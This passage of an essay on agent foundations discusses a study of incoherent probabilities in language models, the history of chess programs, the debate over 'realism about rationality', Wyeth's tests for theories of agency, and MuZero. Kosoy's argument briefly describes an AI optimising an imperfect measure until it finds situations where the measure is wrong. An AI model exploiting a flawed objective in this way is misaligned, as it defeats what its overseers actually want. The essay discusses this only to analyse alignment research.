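Potash asked seven models for each of these probabilities separately, so that no answer could influence another. He compared each model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers, and measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For probabilities near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. He also repeated some of the questions in three wordings to separate persistent gaps from those that came and went with the wording:

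| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The persistent gap can be larger than the average gap because it gives more weight to large errors and covers only the repeated questions. It is also less certain, and the results for Opus, Grok and GLM are all compatible with no persistent gap, though Opus's could be as large as 0.14.

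All the models passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of the possible explanations added up to about 1. They also did well on most problems that gave them every number they needed. The gaps were largest when the evidence was given in words such as "usually" and the claim combined several uncertain parts.

These results support the unpredictability thesis better than Jev's do. The persistent gaps varied from question to question, and any general tendency to answer too high or too low was small and differed between models. Without testing a particular question, an observer would have had little idea which way a model would err. But someone who had tested it could often predict that the same model would repeat the mistake, even when the question was reworded.

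Potash's study also bears indirectly on the bounded-rules thesis. If models were incoherent mainly because they were saving computation, longer reasoning should make them more coherent. But the two most coherent models wrote only about 400 to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek wrote about 16,900. When different wordings of the same question led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more or less coherent. Ajayi and colleagues found that switching reasoning on helped all three GPT-5.4 models, so some reasoning may help even if more of it doesn't. A test of bounded rules would have to compare a model's answers with the most coherent answers it could have given with the same amount of computation, and neither study does this.

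Potash found that models' direct answers were two to five times less accurate where the gap was large than where it was small. Developers can measure the gap without knowing the right answer, so they could use it to find unreliable answers or train models to reduce it. The organisation LawZero is already designing a predictor whose training penalises inconsistent probabilities. Such training could remove even harmless incoherence, because it would penalise incoherence whether or not anyone bet against the model.

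## Whether a theory of ideal agents can inform design

Training that penalises inconsistent probabilities turns one rule from the theory of ideal agents into a score that a computer can calculate. Some AI safety researchers want much more from the theory. They practise unbounded analysis, which means solving a problem assuming unlimited computing power, as a step towards a solution for real machines. Their standard example is chess.

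### From Poe to Deep Blue

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that appeared to play chess. He concluded, correctly, that a person was hidden inside, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, so a machine like Charles Babbage's can carry it out with wheels and gears. But a chess position doesn't determine the next move, and the opponent may reply in many ways.

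In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a machine could play chess perfectly. It would follow every possible sequence of legal moves to the end of the game, and then work backwards. Suppose a player has two possible moves. After the first, the opponent can either win or lose; after the second, the opponent can either draw or lose. The opponent will choose the best reply available, so the player should choose the second move and draw, because the player loses after the first.

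In 1950, Shannon estimated that chess has about 10^120 lines of play. A computer that examined a billion of them per second would need about 3 × 10^103 years to examine them all. He therefore described programs that look only a few moves ahead and judge the resulting positions by a rough measure, such as counting pieces. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

In the meantime, programmers needed several new ideas, including alpha-beta pruning, in which the program skips replies that can't affect its choice. In the example, if the program has already found that the second move guarantees a draw, it can reject the first as soon as it finds one reply that wins for the opponent. With 30 legal moves in every position, looking four moves ahead produces 810,000 final positions. If the program examines the best moves first, pruning reduces the number it must examine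 to 1,799. Shannon's impractical program was useful here because it defined the choice that a shortcut had to preserve.

Advocates of unbounded analysis conclude that anyone who can't write a program to solve a problem, even assuming the program could use unlimited computing power, is confused about what solving it involves. Poe was confused in this way, but Shannon was not, probably because Turing and others had worked out what computation is by then.

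People don't have to find an impractical solution before a practical one, even though any program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on an unlimited one. They might find a practical solution by trial and error and understand it later, or never. Chess is also a favourable case for starting with the impractical solution, because everyone knows the rules and can tell who has won, and a program that cuts its search short can still play reasonably well. A general agent doesn't know the rules of its environment, and no one could run AIXItl, the version of AIXI cut down to a finite size.

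### How the method can fail

Advocates of unbounded analysis also warn that theorists who use it may assume away the hard part of a problem. Suppose an agent wants to build a successor that shares its goals. With unlimited computing power, it could simulate the successor exactly and check everything the successor would do. But an agent that contains a complete simulation of another must be larger than the agent it simulates. If each agent needs 10% more memory than its successor, the fiftieth successor will have less than 1% of the original agent's memory. Assuming exact simulation also leaves out the interesting question of how an agent can trust a successor whose actions it can't work out in advance.

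The recommended remedy is to add whatever the theorist left out as a new requirement and try again. In this case, theorists next considered agents that approve a successor by proving general facts about its behaviour. They didn't know how to build such an agent even with an unlimited search for proofs, so the new version at least exposed a gap in their understanding. They worked on the problem entirely on paper for about nine years.

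A theorist may also hide the hard part in an undefined term. For example, one could define the best chess move as the one with the greatest "ideal goodness", represent this quantity with a Greek letter and write many formulas about it. A programmer would discover that it is undefined when trying to write the code to calculate it.

AIXI interacts with its environment only through actions and percepts, so its definition doesn't cover an agent that can drop an anvil on its own hardware. A theorist could add a term for the value of everything the agent does to itself, but this wouldn't solve the problem without a way to calculate the term. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the difficulties of being an agent that is part of its environment. Such an agent must use models that fit inside the world they describe, and must reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change or work against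 one another.

One test of an unbounded solution is whether someone could write the program if they had an impossibly large computer. This test rules out the undefined "goodness" but not the exact simulation, which is well defined. The warning sign for the exact simulation is that the paper was too easy to write. Neither check fully replaces running a program, because some mistakes appear only when the code runs.

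### Momentum and fitness

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned an assumption behind much of this work, which he called "realism about rationality". He thought realists treated intelligence as something like momentum, when it was more like evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a precise equation, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as important to biology, but no biologist can write an equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its basic traits. Fitness depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria, which is a great advantage in some places and almost none in others.

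He thought realists would find it natural to believe that a simple theory describes intelligence in general. They would also tend to believe that evidence determines one correct credence, even for an agent with limited computing power, and that contradictory preferences are very bad, even in an agent that is good at avoiding money pumps.

Ngo described a conversation with a friend who held such a view. The friend compared accepting a contradiction in one's moral views to accepting that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17), and said the contradiction would break Ngo's thinking if someone scaled his brain up enormously. Ngo replied that a much smarter agent might still be made of parts that fit together badly, and that there might be no single right way to scale a person up.

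Demski, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that he also thought rationality was closer to fitness, but he didn't think this mattered much. Biologists can't calculate an animal's fitness exactly, but they still need the theory of evolution and have built further theories on it, such as kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. Full siblings share half their genes on average, so a gene for helping a sibling can spread if the sibling gains more than twice as many offspring as the helper loses. This rule is useful even when nobody can measure the gains precisely.

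Ngo accepted part of this reply and restated his question as whether intelligence is well defined in the limit, where it would become perfect rationality. Einstein learned a great deal by imagining what happens at the speed of light, but it is not clear what a perfectly fit organism would be. Perhaps it would live forever or have infinitely many offspring, but Ngo doubted that such extremes make sense even to someone who knows evolutionary theory. He thought there might be a theory of the nature of intelligence, but that researchers would be more likely to find it by studying intelligence in practice than in the limit.

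The results about AIXI suggest a mixed answer to Ngo's question. Perfect rationality has a different exact definition for each universal machine. Which machine is used matters far less for prediction than for action, so perfect rationality is much better defined for an agent's beliefs than for its decisions.

Ngo also argued that making an incoherent ideal more realistic wouldn't help much. Demski answered that the older theory that AIXI builds on is already useful. People can handle many gambles sensibly by treating money as utility and calculating expected values, and statisticians could hardly work without probability. These are good examples, but they are mostly small problems in which someone has already listed the possibilities.

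### Whether intelligence has a simple theory

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, argued that people should expect a simple theory of intelligence. A theory of which shapes continents take can be fairly simple because, unlike a formula for the coastline of Africa, it doesn't have to single out one arbitrary continent among all those in the universe. Similarly, a theory of all possible minds need not include the accidental details of the human brain. Kosoy considers rationality even more fundamental than physics, because physicists rely on it to decide which laws to believe.

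She pictures science as a tower whose higher floors deal with more particular things. Some computational limits, such as the usual definition of efficient computation, belong near the bottom because they hold for any ordinary type of computer. The details of a particular processor, body or set of goals belong higher up, where theories become messier.

An aircraft designer can manage without particle physics because the dangers to an aircraft come from things like bad weather and weak materials. In Kosoy's view, the danger from AI comes from a general property of optimisation. If an agent optimises an imperfect measure of what people want, it will tend to find situations in which the measure is wrong. She therefore thinks that AI safety requires understanding agents at the most fundamental level.

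A commenter objected that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The standard way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices (grids of numbers) takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a less obvious way that takes seven. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, using his method repeatedly reduces the total from about 1.07 billion multiplications to 282 million. Mathematicians have since found far more complicated methods that need even fewer steps for enormous matrices. The best methods of thinking might be equally hard to describe.

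Kosoy replied that there might be an endless series of better and more complicated algorithms, but there could still be a simple theory of the problem they solve and of how the computation needed to solve it grows. This seems right, and Legg's result about prediction is an example. Universal prediction can be defined in a few lines, but any program that predicts very well across all simple sequences must be complex. Intelligence could therefore have a simple definition, as Kosoy suggests, even if Ngo is right that nobody will find a simple description of a particular capable agent. A designer who wants to predict what that agent will do needs the description as well as the definition.

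### Getting from theory to a working system

Rohin Shah, whose objection to the coherence argument also dates from 2018, joined this dispute too. In reply to Demski, he listed three claims that would have to be true for MIRI's research to reduce the danger from AI:

1. Researchers can learn more about the rationality of ideal agents than they already know.
2. What they learn will let people build AI systems that they understand better than today's.
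3. This will happen in time to affect real systems.

Shah agreed with the first claim, somewhat agreed with the second and rejected the third. Demski was also pessimistic about the timing, but even more pessimistic about making AI safe without such understanding. He therefore worked on the assumption that there would be enough time. This is a reasonable way to choose what to work on, but it isn't evidence that the theory will be ready.

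They disagreed more about how precise a theory has to be. Programmers can add two numbers without thinking about the circuits underneath, because the circuits almost never give the wrong answer. This reliability lets programmers build a search engine on many layers of earlier work. Shah argued that an imprecise theory supports only conclusions one step from it, such as natural selection's explanation of why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective.

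*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute, divides Shah's argument into three premises: imprecise theories rarely support anything two or more levels above them, real AI systems are at least two levels above mathematical theories of rationality, and those theories will always be imprecise. The page contrasts Ngo, who doubted that the theory of rationality existed, with Shah, who seemed to doubt that having it would help anyone make AI safe.

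Simple arithmetic supports Shah's argument. If a system has ten levels, each behaves as expected 90% of the time, and failures are independent, all ten will behave as expected only 35% of the time. If each level is 99.9% reliable, all ten will behave as expected 99% of the time.

Another commenter answered that engineers can make reliable systems from unreliable parts, as when a computer keeps working after some of its transistors fail. If three components are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, their majority vote will be right about 97% of the time. But engineers using this method have to know how often the parts fail and whether they tend to fail together. No theory of rationality yet provides these figures for a trained neural network.

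Demski thought safety could rest on an argument with a few very likely assumptions, without an accurate model of everything the system does. Computer security often works this way, since designers don't try to predict exactly what an attacker will do. Shah replied that the assumptions must be true of the system people actually build. If nobody can check whether a neural network satisfies a theorem's assumptions, the theorem can't make anyone confident in that network.

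### Ngo's change of view

In an earlier exchange, a commenter compared the realists to early astronomers who assumed that planets move in circles, which was wrong but closer to the truth than expecting no simple rule at all. Ngo answered that planets are unusually easy to describe mathematically. He thought sociologists studying what makes people happy, or investors trying to predict which companies will succeed, would do better with experiments than with elegant equations.

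By 2025 Ngo had changed his mind and basically endorsed something very close to realism about rationality, though he wrote that he would have to reread his original essay to say how close. He also thought researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, he explains that he thinks the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics could improve technical work on AI alignment, and evidence from alignment work could improve those fields.

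Companies and governments are bounded agents, so a theory based on them would not start from unlimited computing power, as AIXI does. Ngo's new view is compatible with his earlier advice to study how intelligence works in practice, but he now expects that study to reveal more general laws.

The role of experiments is disputed. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) defends the mathematical study of agents and finds it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to his current work. He compares the field to the theory of computation, which Turing developed mainly by thinking. An anonymous critic replied that people remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, and that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. The critic added that researchers can now easily test ideas about agents on language models, and that a theory that explains nothing about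 either these models or humans is unlikely to apply to the first very powerful AI.

Altair answered that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about present systems, but that after more than three years he doesn't have one to test yet. Experiments might still help him choose what the theory should describe, for example by showing in which respects a language model behaves like an agent.

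Altair also believed that Turing wanted to understand computation to build better computers. Other commenters replied that Turing wrote his 1936 paper to solve a problem in pure mathematics. The paper is still an example of theory that came before its main application, but it is little evidence of how often theorists succeed when they aim at a particular application with a deadline.

### Wyeth's three tests

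Cole Wyeth, who worked with Hutter on extending AIXI, takes a position between the enthusiasts and the critics. His series of essays *Meta-theory of rationality* considers when a theory of rationality helps people to build agents, to describe them or to become better agents themselves. He divides theories by what they try to choose:

- An action theory chooses the best action.
- A policy theory chooses the best policy when the environment may respond to the policy itself.
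- An agent theory chooses the best agent to build, taking into account its physical form and limited computing power.

Suppose a driver finds a traveller stranded in a desert and can tell whether the traveller would pay $100 on reaching town. The driver will give the traveller a ride only if they would pay. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, so an action theory may recommend keeping the money. But the driver would leave behind a traveller who would keep the money, so paying is the better policy. Wyeth knows of no practical applications of policy theories. He also expects few general results from agent theories such as bounded optimality, because the best program depends so heavily on the machine. He thinks action theories are the most useful.

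Wyeth applies three tests to judge whether a theory is likely to be useful. The first is whether its definitions are robust, meaning that arbitrary choices in the mathematics don't matter and the theory still works fairly well when its assumptions are slightly false. Turing's account of computation passes easily because it doesn't depend on the design of the computer.

Another test is whether an agent can learn from experience what the theory leaves open. For instance, one observer might initially expect a coin to land heads 50% of the time, and another 90%. With suitable starting credences, after six heads in ten tosses they would put the chance of heads on the next toss at 58% and 75%. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, both would put it at 60%.

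Wyeth also looks for a continuous version of the theory, with which engineers could improve a program by many small adjustments. A program with 100 on-off switches has 2^100 settings, and trying one setting may reveal little about the others. If the switches are dials instead, calculus can show which way to turn each dial to reduce the program's error slightly. Engineers train neural networks this way.

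Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, do well on these tests. They assume that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. If V(s) is the value of being in state s, then

V(s) = max(a) [r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, and the sum is over the possible next states s′.

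Suppose a machine earns 10 a day at full speed but has a 20% chance each day of breaking down, and a repair takes a day and costs 10. At low speed it earns 6 a day and never breaks. If each day counts 90% as much as the day before, always running a working machine at full speed is worth 69, and always running it at low speed is worth 60. If a repair costs 30 instead, full speed is worth only 39. To compare these policies, the agent needs only one value for each state of the machine, working or broken, however long its history.

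An agent can learn these probabilities and values from experience, and a neural network can store them in a form that allows small adjustments. Wyeth notes that many video games satisfy the assumptions exactly, and that the methods sometimes work well enough when a task slightly violates those assumptions. But a designer has to choose the states carefully. A single image from a game may show where a ball is but not which way it is moving, so the state may need to include earlier images.

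AIXI is far more general but does less well. Its predictions pass the first two tests, but its actions fail them because a bad universal machine can stop it from ever trying a better policy. Wyeth suspects that a long record of interactions would solve this problem. A record of agents safely leaving a policy could refute the belief that leaving it always brings disaster, but not the belief that the danger begins only after the record ends. The solution therefore still depends on which machine sets the starting credences.

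On the third test, Wyeth argues that training a network to predict the next word is a continuous version of Solomonoff induction. He regards some tree search methods as a partial continuous version of AIXI's planning.

Logical induction can learn which traders to trust, but Wyeth finds it hard to see how it could have a good continuous version. Although the traders' orders vary continuously with prices, the traders are separate programs, and there is usually no path of small improvements from one program to a better one. Wyeth finds the theory interesting but isn't sure it is a necessary step towards understanding real systems.

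The third test depends on how engineers currently build AI, and Wyeth accepts that it is more controversial than the other two. In 1836 no machine could search a game tree, but that would have been a poor reason to reject the idea. A theory can also pass all three tests without influencing any real system.

### What MuZero owes to theory

Wyeth says that MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, was "pretty obviously inspired by AIXI", but the paper that introduced MuZero doesn't support this claim. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) says that MuZero builds on an earlier program, AlphaZero, and names value prediction networks as perhaps the closest precursor to its method. The paper also discusses Markov decision processes, but none of its 49 references is about AIXI. Some influence is still possible,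 since David Silver, one of the lead authors, had previously co-written a paper on approximating AIXI.

MuZero has three parts, which training adjusts together:

- The representation function turns recent observations into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and estimates the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function estimates, from a hidden state, which actions are promising and how much reward will follow.

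MuZero uses a model to search through possible futures before it acts. Like AIXI, it learns from its history and plans to get more reward. But AIXI predicts every percept using all programs, while MuZero uses one model and predicts only the quantities that matter for planning, so the model doesn't have to reproduce the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that planning in terms of individual pixels would be intractable in large problems. MuZero's main innovation therefore saves computation, and an agent with unlimited computing power would not need it.

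MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and slightly surpassed it at Go, without being given the rules of any of these games. AlphaZero, which was given the rules, already played all three at a superhuman level. MuZero also beat the best previous program in 42 of 57 Atari video games.

Theory did contribute to the search. MuZero can examine only a small number of possible futures, so it needs a rule for deciding which action to examine next. With the published settings, the rule is to choose the action with the highest value of roughly

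average result so far + 1.25 × p × √N / (1 + n),

where p is the network's initial preference for the action, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries.

Suppose MuZero's search has made 100 tries. One action has an average result of 0.6 after 80 tries, and the network gave it a preference of 0.5. Another has an average result of 0.45 after only 4 tries, and a preference of 0.2. Their scores are 0.68 and 0.95, so MuZero examines the second action next, even though its average result so far is lower.

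This is a form of metareasoning, because the rule determines what is worth thinking about. Researchers developed such rules from the mathematics of dividing a limited number of trials among options with unknown rewards. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the search method they started from approaches the best policy as the number of tries grows, at least for a single agent. Their program, MuZero, made 800 tries per move in board games and 50 in Atari. A theory of ideal choice with unlimited tries was useful here, but it came with a procedure that also gave good answers after relatively few.

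Shannon's plan is still recognisable in MuZero, which searches part of the game tree and estimates the value of the positions it reaches. MuZero learns to make these estimates instead of counting pieces, and it searches using a learned model instead of the game's rules.

### Systems that nobody derived

The most general AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are large language models and agents built from them. Engineers trained these systems on text and tasks rather than deriving their behaviour from a theory of rationality. This is strong evidence that developers can build capable, general systems without first working out how an agent with unlimited computing power would solve the problem of intelligence.

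Demski had allowed for this in the dispute over realism. He wrote that people might well make AI more capable "blindly", using large amounts of computing power and many tricks, but he thought they would need better understanding to align such systems with high confidence. He was right about capability. Whether high confidence in alignment requires better understanding is still unsettled, because developers can align a system without being highly confident that they have succeeded.

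These models also fit Ngo's original picture in some ways. A trained network has a vast number of adjustable parts, and its answers can depend on small changes in wording. Nate Soares of MIRI has himself predicted that the first minds people build will be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. But some regularities seem to appear as models improve. More capable models tend to have fewer circular preferences, and the recent models that Potash tested passed simple checks of the probability axioms but failed harder ones. Evaluators used the axioms to decide what to measure, although nobody had used them to build the models.

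Kosoy's distinction between a simple theory and its complicated instances also applies to these systems. The rule for training a network to predict text is short, and the resulting network is enormous. But knowing the rule doesn't let anyone predict in detail what the network will learn. Kosoy attributes this to the field being young. A commenter suggested that proving things about some complicated systems may be intractable. The success of present models doesn't show which explanation is right.

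Wyeth offers more direct evidence for his position. In the discussion of Altair's essay, he says he predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting the output of randomly chosen programs without special training, and that an experiment apparently confirmed this. This is what one would expect if language models approximate Solomonoff induction. But a system that had learned many common patterns for other reasons might also do reasonably well, and Wyeth admits that the connection is very loose.

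He also mentions Peter Bloem's finding that first training a model on data like this improved its later predictions of text. If this holds up, it is more useful to designers because it suggests what to train a model on.

Wyeth proposes a demanding standard for theorists, which is that mathematical work on decisions should typically lead to a machine learning paper within five years. Metareasoning easily meets this standard, since developers now use it to decide how long language models should think. But logical induction dates from 2016, and Wyeth still can't see how to make a continuous version of it.

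Wyeth hopes that better theory will let engineers divide a trained system into parts with known purposes, such as one that predicts and another that plans. MuZero is already divided this way, but that doesn't make it easy to understand. Its hidden states don't have to correspond to anything in the game, so a person may not be able to interpret what one part passes to the other.

The functions of MuZero's parts also overlap. When Schrittwieser and colleagues reduced the search to a single simulation, so that MuZero chose its moves using only the network's move probabilities, it still played Atari games well. They suggest that the network had learned to reproduce some of what the search did during training. An engineer who examined only the search would therefore miss part of MuZero's planning.
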